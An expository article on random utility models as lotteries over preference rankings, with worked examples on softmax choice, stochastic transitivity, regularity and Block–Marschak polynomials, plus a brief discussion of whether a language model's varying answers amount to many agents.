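# Random utility models as lotteries over preference rankings, and whether stochastic language-model answers amount to many agents

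## What is a random utility model?

A random utility model is a mathematical description of choices that vary. It assumes, as economists usually do, that people choose the available option they rank highest, but it lets the ranking vary randomly from one choice to the next. Psychologists devised the first such models to study how people judge weights and shades of grey. Economists later adopted them to estimate demand for goods such as cars, and researchers have begun to fit them to the answers of language models.

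Random utility models exist because people who face the same options twice often choose differently the second time. The psychologist Thurstone started from this fact in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), noting that an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on successive occasions gives different verdicts. People also reverse their economic choices. According to Strzalecki's textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), the fraction of reversals is substantial whether days or minutes separate the trials, so a slow change of taste can hardly be the whole explanation. A theory that gives each person one fixed preference ranking predicts the same choice from the same options every time. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki point out that such deterministic theories cannot account for the choices observed in many settings.

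### Terms

An *alternative* is one of the finitely many options that someone can choose. X is the set of all alternatives, and n is their number. If a canteen only ever serves soup, salad and pie, then n = 3. A *menu*, D, is the subset of X on offer on one occasion. On a day when the pie has run out, the menu is {soup, salad}.

The *choice frequency* p(x, D) is the probability that the chooser takes x when the menu is D. If a customer has a 70% chance of taking the soup on days without pie, then p(soup, {soup, salad}) = 0.7. Since the customer always takes something, p(salad, {soup, salad}) = 0.3. The theory concerns these probabilities, which a count of plates over a hundred days only estimates.

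A *ranking* orders all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. Soup, then salad, then pie is one of the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible rankings of those three alternatives. In general, n alternatives have n! rankings, so ten alternatives have 3,628,800.

A utility function assigns a number to each alternative, with higher numbers for better ones. In a *random utility model*, chance picks a utility function U, independently of the menu, and the chooser takes the available alternative with the highest number. In symbols,

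p(x, D) = probability that U(x) > U(y) for every other y in D.

Suppose that our customer's utilities for soup, salad and pie are 3, 2, 1 with probability 0.7 and 1, 2, 3 with probability 0.3. From the full menu, the customer takes soup 70% of the time, pie 30% of the time, and salad never. When the pie runs out, the customer takes salad on the days when soup ranks last, so salad's frequency rises from 0 to 30%. The same two utility functions, with the same probabilities, determine the choice frequencies for every menu, so comparing choices across menus can show that the model is wrong.

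### A running example

The running example from here on has three alternatives, a, b and c, with fixed weights 3, 2 and 1. The chooser follows the *softmax rule*, also known as Luce's rule or logit, which means it picks each alternative with a frequency equal to that alternative's weight divided by the sum of the weights on the menu. It picks a with frequency 3/6 from the full menu and 3/5 from {a, b}.

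| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| {a, b} | 3/5 | 2/5 | – |
| {a, c} | 3/4 | – | 1/4 |
| {b, c} | – | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Nothing in this rule mentions a random utility, but a random utility model produces exactly these frequencies. Give each alternative x a random waiting time T(x), with probability e^(−wt) that it lasts longer than t, where w is the weight of x. Let the chooser take whichever alternative on the menu arrives first, which amounts to setting U(x) = −T(x). The density for x arriving at time t is w e^(−wt), and the probability that every other alternative on the menu is still waiting at that moment is the product of their own terms e^(−wt). If W is the sum of all the weights on the menu, including that of x, then

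p(x, D) = ∫ w e^(−Wt) dt = w / W, with t running from zero to infinity,

which is the softmax rule.

Replacing −T(x) with −ln T(x) preserves the order of the alternatives and gives the utility the more familiar form of ln w plus noise. The noise has the same distribution for every alternative, called the double exponential or Gumbel distribution. The running example is therefore also an *independent-noise model*, in which each alternative has a fixed utility (here about 1.10, 0.69 and 0) plus independent, identically distributed noise. Other noise distributions can reproduce the softmax frequencies on pairs, but only the double exponential still does so when menus of three are included.

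### The two assumptions

The model's main restriction is that chance picks the utility function independently of the menu. Without it, the model could fit any table of choice frequencies, because for each menu D, chance could pick, with probability p(x, D), a utility function that ranks x highest. Real choices can violate this restriction. A diner who sees oysters on the menu may take them as a sign of a good kitchen and order the fish instead of the omelette. The oysters then change the odds between the other two dishes by changing the diner's view of the fish. The model doesn't allow the menu to affect the diner's utilities in this way.

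The other assumption is that ties have probability zero. Without it, every utility function could give every alternative the number 0. Every choice from every menu would then count as a choice of the best, so the model would again fit any frequencies. With continuous noise, as in the waiting times above, ties have probability zero automatically. In a model with a short list of utility functions, like the canteen customer's, the assumption holds if no function on the list gives two alternatives the same number. Since there are no ties, each draw of a utility function puts the alternatives in a strict order, so a random utility model is equivalent to a *lottery over rankings*, a probability distribution over the n! rankings.

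### Noise or changing tastes

Many textbooks write a random utility as v(x) + ε(x), a fixed value plus a random error, which suggests that a person has one set of tastes and acts on them imprecisely. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) notes that this form loses no generality when there are finitely many alternatives. For example, the canteen customer's average utilities for soup, salad and pie are 2.4, 2 and 1.6. If we treat these averages as the fixed values, the errors are +0.6, 0 and −0.6 on 70% of days and −1.4, 0 and +1.4 on the rest. This describes the customer as having one set of tastes plus noise and leaves every choice frequency unchanged. The independent-noise model is narrower because it requires the errors to be independent across alternatives, whereas here pie's utility falls whenever soup's rises.

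Where the noise enters a random utility model affects what a single draw looks like. Echenique and Tserenjigmid compare two models of choice between gambles, both built around an expected-utility maximizer, someone who values a gamble by weighting the utility of each prize by its probability. In one model, independent noise is added to the utility of each gamble as a whole, and the utility function drawn is, with probability one, not an expected-utility function. In the other, the noise is added to the utilities of the prizes, and every draw is an expected-utility function. So a chooser may follow expected utility on average even though all the individual draws violate it. Anyone who wants to treat each draw as a separate agent has to account for this.

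### Many people or one

The examples so far have followed one customer, but the same frequencies can also describe a population. *Stochastic Choice* (2016), a chapter of the textbook *Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes two readings of p(x, D). On the population reading, there are many people with stable and possibly different tastes, and p(x, D) is the fraction who choose x from menu D. On the single-chooser reading, one individual's choices really are random, and p(x, D) is the probability that this individual chooses x from D.

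The mathematics is the same for one person whose ranking varies and for a population of people with fixed rankings. We can replace the customer who wants soup most on 70% of days with ten customers, seven of whom always rank soup first, then salad, then pie, while the other three always rank them in reverse. If a cashier serves one of the ten at random each day and counts only how many plates of each dish are taken, the expected totals are the same as before, whichever dishes have run out. The cashier could distinguish the ten customers from the single changeable one only by recording who took which plate, because each of the ten always chooses the same dish from the same menu.

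Population data often lack this information. The chapter gives the example of a wine store and a cheese store, where we may know how many people bought Italian wine and how many bought French cheese, but not whether they were the same people. If 60% of a town's shoppers choose the Italian wine and 50% choose the French cheese, the share who choose both could be anything from 10% to 50%.

Thurstone described both readings. In his Case I, a single observer judges each pair many times, and in his Case II, each member of a group judges each pair once. He used the same equation for both but thought it less secure for a group. For the single observer, he defined the psychological scale so that the impressions a specimen makes over time follow a normal curve. For a group, the normal curve is an assumption about how people differ, and he thought it safe only when no prejudice about some feature of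 the specimens had split the group "in some curious way". The canteen's seven soup-lovers and three pie-lovers are split in this way, but a general random utility model can accommodate them because it does not restrict the shape of the distribution.

Reading a random utility model as a description of one person leaves open why that person's choices vary. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* uses the random preference theory of the economists Loomes and Sugden, in which each person has a set of preference orderings and chance selects which one they use for each decision. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also list mistakes and a liking for randomization as possible causes. Fudenberg and his co-authors develop another account, in which controlling one's choices precisely takes effort, or in which a person unsure of their own utility prefers to randomize. Such a person's choices would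 vary even without a set of preference orderings to draw from. Variation in someone's choices is therefore weak evidence for the random preference theory, even where the frequencies happen to fit it.

### History

Thurstone's law of 1927 is the oldest of these models. Each stimulus produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value S, with a spread σ that he called its discriminal dispersion, and the observer prefers the stimulus whose impression is higher at that moment. If the proportion of judgments in favour of stimulus 1 corresponds to z standard deviations on the normal curve, then

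S₁ − S₂ = z √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. Thurstone saw that with a separate r for every pair there would always be more unknowns than equations, so he worked through a series of simplifications. The simplest, Case V, sets r to zero and all the spreads equal, which leaves S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 z with the common spread as the unit. This is an independent-noise model with normal noise.

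The psychologist R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) starts from an axiom about the choice frequencies themselves. According to Decision Science News, one consequence is the ratio rule, which gives each alternative a positive strength and makes its probability that strength divided by the sum of the strengths in the menu. The running example follows this rule, so a is chosen one and a half times as often as b both in {a, b} and in the full menu.

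Thurstone's Case V and Luce's rule are very hard to tell apart using choices between pairs. In the running example, a beats b with frequency 3/5 and b beats c with frequency 2/3. Under Case V, these frequencies correspond to distances of 0.36 between a and b and 0.61 between b and c, which together imply that a beats c with frequency 0.753. Luce's rule gives 0.750. An experimenter would need tens of thousands of judgments of that pair to detect the difference.

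Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a Cowles Foundation discussion paper published in 1960, dropped the assumption of a particular noise distribution. They asked which choice frequencies could come from some random ordering of the alternatives, and found necessary conditions. They were modelling individual choice, and *On ordinal utility*, a later paper on the method of these models, describes their model as a probabilistic version of the neoclassical theory of individual choice. In 1978 the psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that the conditions are also sufficient, and He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, accordingly credit the characterization to both works.

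### Language models

At each step, a language model computes a score for every possible next piece of text, the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one piece at random using those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If three one-word answers had the scores 1.10, 0.69 and 0 and no other answer were possible, their frequencies at the standard sampling setting would match those of the running example's full menu. But a shorter menu is a different prompt, for which the model computes new scores. Its architecture therefore does not guarantee that a will be chosen over b with frequency 3/5, or even that any random utility model fits all the menus together.

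If a random utility model fits a language model's answer frequencies, then a lottery over preference rankings would produce the same frequencies. The same is true of the softmax rule in the running example, which uses only three fixed weights. If we treated each ranking as an agent, we would have to call the softmax rule a crowd of agents too. This is a reason to doubt that a language model is several agents just because its varying answers can be written as a lottery over rankings.

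## Why is every random utility model a lottery over rankings?

Someone who takes the best available alternative uses only the order of the utilities, not their sizes. The canteen customer takes soup over salad when the utilities are 3 and 2, and would also take it if they were 300 and 2. Utility functions that rank the alternatives in the same order therefore lead to the same choice from every menu, so we can replace the random utility function with a random ranking without changing any choice frequency. Block and Marschak proved this in their paper on random orderings. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) cites the result as Theorem 3.1 of that paper.

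### The proof

The utility functions in a random utility model can be sorted into classes, one for each ranking. If abc stands for the ranking with a first, b second and c last, its class contains every utility function with U(a) > U(b) > U(c). A function without ties puts the alternatives in exactly one order, so it belongs to exactly one class. Let q(r) be the probability of drawing a function from the class of ranking r. Functions with ties have probability zero, so the n! numbers q(r) add up to one and form a lottery over rankings.

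This lottery has the same choice frequencies as the original model. The chooser takes x from the menu D when U(x) > U(y) for every other y in D. This holds for every function in the class of r if r places x above the rest of D, and for no function in that class otherwise. Adding up the classes gives

p(x, D) = the sum of q(r) over all rankings r that place x above every other member of D.

Doignon and Saito (2022), in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, use this formula to define the model's predictions.

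Conversely, every lottery q over rankings gives a random utility model with the same choice frequencies. Each ranking r has a utility function that assigns n to its first alternative, n − 1 to its second, and so on down to 1. A ranking r is drawn with probability q(r), and the chooser uses its utility function. None of these functions has ties, the draw does not depend on the menu, and x has the highest utility in D exactly when r places x above the rest of D. Any other numbers in the same order would work as well.

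In the canteen example, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for soup, salad and pie belong to the class "soup, salad, pie", and utilities of 1, 2 and 3 belong to the class "pie, salad, soup". The lottery assigns these two rankings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and each of the other four rankings probability zero. With continuous noise there are infinitely many utility functions, but for three dishes they still fall into only six classes.

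### Where the proof uses the two assumptions

Because the distribution of utilities is menu-independent, q(r) is the same for every menu. If the distribution changed with the menu, we could still sort the utility functions into classes, but we would get a separate lottery for each menu. The diner who sees oysters as a sign of a good kitchen would have one lottery for menus with oysters and another for menus without them, and the first would not constrain the second.

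Without menu-independence, the model could fit any choice frequencies. Chang and colleagues show that it can approximate any choice frequencies even if only the fixed utilities change with the menu. Economists rule this out by assuming menu-independence. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) call it a primitive postulate of preference theory that people have their tastes before they are assigned their options.

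Without ties, every utility function belongs to a class. Suppose the customer is indifferent between soup and salad with probability 0.2. The utility functions with this tie belong to no class, so the numbers q(r) add up to only 0.8. We can assign the missing 0.2 to rankings if the customer breaks the tie by a rule that does not depend on the menu. For example, if the customer always takes soup when the two are tied, we can add the 0.2 to the rankings with soup just above salad. But if the customer breaks the tie by taking soup on days with pie and salad on days without it, no single ranking describes these choices.

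Under some definitions of a random utility model, x is chosen when its utility is at least as high as that of every other alternative on the menu, with no mention of ties. These definitions rule out ties indirectly. On a menu of two, a tie would count towards both alternatives, so their choice frequencies would add up to one plus the probability of a tie. The frequencies must add up to one, so that probability is zero.

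### What a ranking leaves out

Replacing utilities with rankings discards strength of preference. Suppose we change the canteen customer's second utility function from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 300, so that on 30% of days the customer is desperate for pie. Every choice stays the same, because pie was already the favourite on those days. But the average utility of pie rises from 1.6 to 90.7, while soup stays at 2.4 and salad at 2, so pie replaces soup as the dish with the highest average. We therefore cannot tell from the choice frequencies which dish has the highest average utility. If we describe the customer as having one set of tastes plus noise, and take the average utilities as the tastes, almost any tastes can fit the same choices.

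The strength of preference that independent-noise models appear to recover depends on their assumptions about the noise. In the running example, a beats b with frequency 3/5. If the noise has the double exponential distribution with the same spread for every alternative, this frequency corresponds to a utility gap of ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41. In the lottery, 3/5 is just the total weight of the rankings that place a above b.

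### The lottery behind the softmax rule

In the running example, the random waiting times that produced the softmax frequencies also determine the lottery, because each ranking is the order in which a, b and c arrive. Alternative a arrives first with probability 3/6 = 1/2, its softmax frequency from the full menu. The waiting times are exponential, so the time already spent waiting does not affect the time that remains. After a arrives, b therefore still arrives before c with probability 2/3. The ranking abc has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the same calculation gives the probabilities of the other five rankings.

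| Ranking | First place × second place | Weight | In sixtieths |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 1/2 × 2/3 | 1/3 | 20 |
| acb | 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 | 10 |
| bac | 1/3 × 3/4 | 1/4 | 15 |
| bca | 1/3 × 1/4 | 1/12 | 5 |
| cab | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 | 6 |
| cba | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 | 4 |

The weights add up to one, and they reproduce the frequencies for every menu. For example, a ranks above b in abc, acb and cab, whose weights add up to 20 + 10 + 6 = 36 sixtieths, or 3/5. Similarly, a ranks above c in abc, acb and bac, whose weights add up to 45 sixtieths, or 3/4. With three alternatives, this is the only lottery that fits, though with four or more there can be several.

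The softmax rule builds a ranking from the top. It chooses the first alternative from the full menu, the second from what is left, and so on until nothing remains. The weight of a ranking is the product of these choice frequencies. Every softmax frequency is positive, so all n! rankings have positive weight.

A model with one fixed utility per alternative plus noise is thus a mixture over all six rankings. The fixed utilities rank the alternatives abc, but this ranking comes up in only a third of draws, and its reversal in one out of fifteen. With ten alternatives, the softmax rule is a mixture of 3,628,800 rankings, yet nine ratios between the alternatives' weights determine all of their probabilities. The number of rankings in a lottery is therefore a poor guide to how complicated the chooser is.

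### What independent noise rules out

Independent-noise models are lotteries over rankings, but they leave out many other such lotteries. Fixed utilities plus unrestricted noise can describe any random utility model, and the slides *“Stochastic Choice Theory” by Tomasz Strzalecki* (Im, 2024) report that this remains true when the noise must have a density. The utility functions in the proof have values n, n − 1, ..., 1, and a continuous error of less than 0.4 in size can be added to each value. Neighbouring values are one unit apart, so no ranking changes. Independent-noise models are more restrictive because they require the noise to be independent and identically distributed across alternatives.

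Every independent-noise model therefore satisfies *strong stochastic transitivity*, which we can check using pairs alone. This condition says that if a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time, then a beats c at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies.

To prove this, write v for the fixed utilities and ε for the noise. The chooser takes a over b when v(a) + ε(a) > v(b) + ε(b), which is the same as ε(b) − ε(a) < v(a) − v(b). Because the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, the difference between two of them has the same distribution for every pair, and this distribution is symmetric about zero. Let F(d) be the probability that the difference is less than d. Then

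p(a, {a, b}) = F(v(a) − v(b)).

F never falls as d rises, and F(0) = 1/2 by symmetry. F is also strictly increasing at d = 0, because two independent draws from the same distribution have a positive probability of landing within any given distance of each other. So if a beats b at least half the time, v(a) must be at least as high as v(b).

Suppose that a beats b and b beats c, each at least half the time. The gaps v(a) − v(b) and v(b) − v(c) are both zero or positive. Their sum is v(a) − v(c), so this gap is at least as large as either one. Since F never decreases, a beats c at least as often as the larger of the two frequencies, which is strong stochastic transitivity. In the running example, the two frequencies are 3/5 and 2/3, so a must beat c at least 2/3 of the time, and it does so 3/4 of the time.

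The proof holds whatever the shape of the noise distribution, so it covers both Thurstone's Case V and the softmax rule. If choice frequencies violate strong stochastic transitivity, changing the noise distribution cannot make an independent-noise model fit them.

### A cycle from three rankings

Now consider the lottery that gives a weight of 1/3 to each of abc, bca and cab.

| Ranking | a above b? | b above c? | c above a? |
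|---|---|---|---|
| abc | yes | yes | no |
| bca | no | yes | yes |
| cab | yes | no | yes |

Each column has two yeses, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with frequency 2/3. Strong stochastic transitivity would require a to beat c at least 2/3 of the time, but a does so only 1/3 of the time. This also violates the weak version of the condition, which requires only that a beat c at least half the time. No independent-noise model can match these frequencies, although the lottery is still a random utility model. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, traces the example to Condorcet's voting paradox of 1785, in which three voters with consistent rankings produce majorities for a over b, b over c and c over a.

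The three frequencies in such a cycle cannot all exceed 2/3. Any single ranking satisfies at most two of "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a", so in any lottery over rankings the three frequencies add up to at most 2.

We can also write this lottery as fixed utilities plus noise. If we give the first alternative in each ranking a utility of 3, the second 2 and the third 1, then a, b and c each have a utility of 3, 2 or 1 with equal probability. Each alternative's utility is then a fixed 2 plus noise of +1, 0 or −1. The noise is identically distributed across the alternatives but not independent, since whenever a's noise is +1, b's is 0 and c's is −1.

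Independent noise with different distributions can produce a cycle too. Suppose we draw the utility of a from 2, 4 and 9, that of b from 1, 6 and 8, and that of c from 3, 5 and 7, independently and with equal probabilities. All three averages are 5, but of the nine equally likely combinations for each pair, a beats b in five, b beats c in five and c beats a in five. To guarantee strong stochastic transitivity, we therefore need to assume both that the noise is independent and that it is identically distributed.

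### Violations in real choices

Frequencies can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. In data from a snack-food experiment that Si analyses, the subjects as a group chose KitKat over M&M's with frequency 0.84, M&M's over fruit snacks with frequency 0.58, and KitKat over fruit snacks with frequency 0.61. An independent-noise model would need the last frequency to be at least 0.84. Si gives a lottery that fits all three:

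| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Most people in this imagined population prefer KitKat to M&M's, but they disagree about whether fruit snacks are better or worse than both.

However, a violation does not guarantee that some lottery fits. Suppose a beats b with frequency 0.9, b beats c with frequency 0.9, and a beats c with frequency only 0.6. In a lottery, c would have to rank above a in 40% of draws. Each of those draws must also place b above a or c above b, but each of these happens in only 10% of draws, so together they cover at most 20%. Si explains frequencies of this kind by *comparison difficulty*. A person might have one ranking, abc, and find it easy to compare a with b and b with c but hard to compare a with c. The violation would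 then come from that difficulty rather than from a variety of rankings.

### Strong stochastic transitivity does not guarantee a lottery

Independent noise implies strong stochastic transitivity, which is a weaker condition. Si's results imply that pairwise choice frequencies satisfying this condition always come from some lottery over rankings when there are at most six alternatives. With seven alternatives, some such frequencies do not come from any lottery over rankings.

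In the counterexample, Si numbers the alternatives from 1 to 7, with the lower number favoured in every pair. If the numbers differ by one or two, the favourite wins slightly more than half the time, say 51%. If they differ by three or more, it wins almost always, say 99%. These frequencies satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because a wider gap never lowers the favourite's chances. Si explains that no lottery fits them because a population would have to be almost evenly split over close pairs while almost everyone agreed on distant pairs.

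We can turn this into a count. Call it an upset when a ranking places the higher number above the lower one, and arrange seven of the possible upsets in a ring:

5–7, 3–5, 1–3, 3–4, 4–6, 2–4, 4–5, and back to 5–7.

Two neighbouring upsets in the ring always imply an upset in a distant pair. For example, if 3 ranks above 1 and 4 ranks above 3, then 4 ranks above 1. A draw without a distant upset therefore has no two neighbouring upsets, so it has at most three of the seven close upsets. The seven pairs of neighbours imply upsets in seven distant pairs. Each of these distant upsets happens in 1% of draws, so at most 7% of draws contain any of them. Even if all seven close upsets happened in every one of those draws, the average number per draw could not exceed 0.93 × 3 + 0.07 × 7 = 3.28. But each close upset has to happen in 49% of draws, which makes the average 7 × 0.49 = 3.43, so no lottery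 over rankings can produce both the 49% and the 1% rates.

### Mixtures of softmax rules

A chooser might also switch between several softmax rules. Suppose that chance picks rule k with probability π(k), independently of the menu, and that the chooser then applies that rule. Each rule is a lottery over rankings, so it gives ranking r some weight q(k, r). The chance of ending up with ranking r is

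q(r) = π(1) q(1, r) + π(2) q(2, r) + ...,

and these numbers form a single lottery over rankings. Any mixture of softmax rules is therefore again a random utility model. The same argument works for a mixture of any random utility models, as long as the probabilities π(k) do not depend on the menu.

A mixture of softmax rules need not be a softmax rule. Suppose the chooser gives a, b and c the running example's weights of 3, 2 and 1 half the time, and weights of 1, 2 and 3 the other half. The chooser then picks each option from the full menu with frequency 1/3, but picks b over a from the pair with frequency 8/15, the average of 2/5 and 2/3. The odds of a against b are therefore even on the full menu and 7 to 8 on the pair, whereas a single softmax rule would keep them constant.

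Mixtures can also violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though each of their components satisfies it. For each ranking in the three-ranking cycle, take a softmax rule that gives weights of 100, 10 and 1 to the first, second and third alternatives. If the chooser uses the three rules equally often, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with frequency 0.609. With weights of 10,000, 100 and 1, each frequency is 0.660, and steeper weights bring it as close to 2/3 as we like. Mixing one steep softmax rule for each ranking can likewise approximate any lottery over rankings on a finite set.

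McFadden and Train proved a more general result for *mixed logit*, the economists' name for mixtures of softmax rules whose utilities depend on the alternatives' attributes. Under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model's choice frequencies as closely as desired. They note that their theorem does not establish how many terms a good approximation needs. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) adds that this flexibility makes mixed logit hard to identify and estimate.

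The result requires utilities to vary flexibly enough with attributes. Chang and colleagues study the common case in which a utility is a weighted sum of a few recorded characteristics. In their application to DVD sales, with four products and two characteristics, such models cannot approximate half of the 24 rankings well. If we plot the four DVDs as points on a plane, each pair of taste weights corresponds to a direction and ranks the DVDs by how far they lie in that direction. As the direction turns through a full circle, the ranking changes only when two DVDs are equally far along it. This happens twice for each of the six pairs, so at most twelve of the 24 rankings can occur. Adding more characteristics, or powers and products of the existing ones, removes the restriction. In general, the number of characteristics has to be at least one less than the number of alternatives.

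### Two meanings of "random utility model"

Doignon and Saito note that economists use "random utility model" to mean a probability distribution over strict rankings. Psychologists often replace strict rankings with other kinds of order, such as orders that allow ties. Machine-learning papers can use the term much more narrowly. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, which tests language models against independent noise, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use it only for fixed scores plus independent, identically distributed noise. Under that definition, they state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

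The statement is correct under their definition, but the three-ranking cycle is a counterexample under the economists' definition. If a language model's choices between pairs violate strong stochastic transitivity, that rules out random utility models in the narrow sense, but a lottery over rankings may still fit the choices. A mixture of softmax rules proposed as an alternative to "random utility" is itself a random utility model in the wide sense.

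## Which choice frequencies can a lottery over rankings produce?

A lottery over rankings can produce cycles, which independent noise cannot, but it cannot produce every table of choice frequencies. If a chooser has one fixed ranking, the table contains only zeros and ones. The tables a lottery can produce are averages of these zero-one tables, weighted by the probability of each ranking.

Searching directly for suitable weights soon becomes impractical, because n alternatives have n! rankings. If we know the choice frequencies for every menu, a theorem that Falmagne completed in 1978 makes the search unnecessary. Each alternative in each menu has a number, called a *Block–Marschak polynomial*, calculated from these frequencies. Ten alternatives give 5,120 of these numbers, compared with more than three million rankings. A lottery over rankings can produce the frequencies exactly when none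 of the numbers is negative. The simplest of these inequalities express a condition called regularity.

### Regularity and decoys

*Regularity* is the condition that adding alternatives to a menu never raises the choice frequency of one already there. Every lottery over rankings satisfies it, because a ranking that places soup above both salad and pie also places soup above salad. So in every draw where the canteen customer takes soup from the full menu, the customer would also take soup from {soup, salad}. In the running example, a's frequency falls from 3/5 to 1/2 when c is added to {a, b}.

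Adding a decoy can violate regularity. Suppose a canteen sells a large bowl of soup and a pie at the same price, and customers choose each of them half the time. The canteen then adds a small bowl of soup at the same price. Hardly anyone wants the small bowl, but it makes the large one look like a bargain, and the frequency with which customers choose the large bowl rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

No lottery over rankings can produce this rise. Let a be the large bowl, b the pie and d the decoy. The frequency of a on {a, b} minus its frequency on {a, b, d} is the total weight of the rankings that place a above b but below d. The only such ranking is dab, so its weight would have to be 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Weights are probabilities and cannot be negative, so no noise distribution can produce the rise either. Like the oysters in the earlier example, the decoy changes how customers see another dish.

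Adding an alternative can change the odds between two others without violating regularity. In the earlier mixture of two softmax rules, adding c changed the odds of a against b, but it lowered a's frequency from 7/15 to 1/3. A single softmax rule cannot produce such a change in odds. A lottery over rankings can, but it cannot raise the frequency of an existing alternative when a new one is added.

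### Two rivals at once

Lotteries also restrict how the losses from several new rivals add up. Suppose x is on the menu D, and we can add z, w or both. Adding z takes from x the draws in which x is the best of D but ranks below z. Adding w takes the draws in which x is the best of D but ranks below w. Adding both takes the draws in which x ranks below at least one of them, so x cannot lose more to the two rivals together than the sum of what it loses to each alone. In symbols,

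p(x, D) − p(x, D ∪ {z}) − p(x, D ∪ {w}) + p(x, D ∪ {z, w}) ≥ 0.

The left side is the probability of drawing a ranking in which x is the best option in D and both z and w rank above x. Saito (2019) proves this inequality and regularity in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*.

This condition is easy to overlook, as an example in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) shows. The paper keeps the menu fixed and varies which products carry a label such as "best-seller", but the arithmetic is the same. Product a has 80% of sales when it alone carries the label, 65% when either one of its two rivals also carries it, and 40% when all three do. Its share falls with each new label, which looks like ordinary competition among customers with different tastes. But each rival's label alone lowers a's share by 15 percentage points, so the two together should lower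 it by at most 30, and they lower it by 40. The alternating sum is 0.8 − 0.65 − 0.65 + 0.4 = −0.1. No population of customers could produce these shares if each customer maximizes utility and a label can only raise the utility of the product that carries it.

### The Block–Marschak polynomials

The same reasoning extends to any number of rivals. For a menu D and an alternative x in D, the Block–Marschak polynomial is

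K(x, D) = Σ (−1)^|E∖D| p(x, E),

where the sum runs over all menus E that contain D, including D itself, and |E∖D| is the number of alternatives that E adds to D. Menus that add an even number of alternatives count positively, and menus that add an odd number count negatively. A menu with one alternative has a choice frequency of 1.

If a lottery produces the frequencies, K(x, D) is the probability that x ranks above the rest of D and below everything outside D. In the running example,

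K(a, {a, b}) = 3/5 − 1/2 = 1/10.

This is the weight of cab, the only ranking in which a is above b and below c. Similarly,

K(a, {a}) = 1 − 3/5 − 3/4 + 1/2 = 3/20.

Here a has to rank below both b and c, which happens in bca and cba. Their weights, 5 and 4 sixtieths, add up to 3/20. The full list of polynomials, in sixtieths, is:

| Menu D | K(a, D) | K(b, D) | K(c, D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 30 | 20 | 10 |
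| {a, b} | 6 | 4 | – |
| {a, c} | 15 | – | 5 |
| {b, c} | – | 20 | 10 |
| {a} | 9 | – | – |
| {b} | – | 16 | – |
| {c} | – | – | 35 |

### Why the polynomials cannot be negative

Given a lottery over rankings, let h(x, E) be the probability that E consists of exactly x and everything that ranks below x. Saito presents a proof by the economists Barberá and Pattanaik that uses inclusion–exclusion to show that K(x, D) = h(x, D).

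Consider the draws in which x is the best of D. In each of them, the set made up of x and everything below it contains D. Each draw has only one such set, so we can sort the draws by it and add up their probabilities:

p(x, D) = the sum of h(x, E) over all sets E that contain D.

For example, a beats b when a ranks first or when only c ranks above it, so p(a, {a, b}) = 30/60 + 6/60 = 3/5.

Now substitute this formula for every choice frequency in the definition of K(x, D), and count how often each h(x, U) appears. Suppose U contains D and m further alternatives. Then h(x, U) appears once for every menu E that contains D and lies inside U. The number of such menus that add i alternatives to D is "m choose i", and each has the sign (−1)^i. The total coefficient of h(x, U) is therefore

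1 − m + m(m − 1)/2 − ... = (1 − 1)^m,

by the binomial formula. This is zero whenever m is at least 1. Only U = D is left, with a coefficient of 1, so K(x, D) = h(x, D). Since h(x, D) is a probability, it cannot be negative.

### The theorem

By Falmagne's theorem, this condition is also sufficient. Given choice frequencies for every menu, some lottery over rankings produces them if and only if K(x, D) ≥ 0 for every menu D and every x in D.

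Sources differ slightly on who proved necessity. Saito credits Block and Marschak with the whole proof, but Doignon and Saito credit them only with the inequalities for menus of two, and Falmagne with the rest. Barberá and Pattanaik published the same theorem in economics in 1986 without knowing of Falmagne's paper in mathematical psychology.

To prove sufficiency, we have to construct a lottery from a list of non-negative polynomials. Fiorini's *A short proof of a theorem of Falmagne* (2004) does this by treating the polynomials as flows through a network.

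### Rankings as paths

Fiorini's network has one node for every set of alternatives, including the empty set. An arc leads from each set to every set formed by adding one alternative to it. With the alternatives a, b and c, there are eight nodes and twelve arcs. For example, the arc from {c} to {b, c} adds b.

Each ranking is a path from the empty set to the full set X, adding the worst alternative first and the best last. The ranking abc is the path

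∅ → {c} → {b, c} → {a, b, c}.

When a path adds x and arrives at D, D contains x and everything x beats, but nothing that beats x. So if we send each ranking's weight along its path, the total weight on the arc that adds x and arrives at D is the probability that x ranks above the rest of D and below everything outside D, which is K(x, D). Cheung and Masatlioglu draw the arcs in the other direction, so each path starts from the full set and removes the best alternative first.

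There is one arc for each polynomial. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) give the number of arcs as n·2^(n−1) in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. This number also grows quickly, but much more slowly than n!.

The proof runs in the opposite direction, starting with only the choice frequencies. We place K(x, D) on each arc and try to recover a set of weighted paths.

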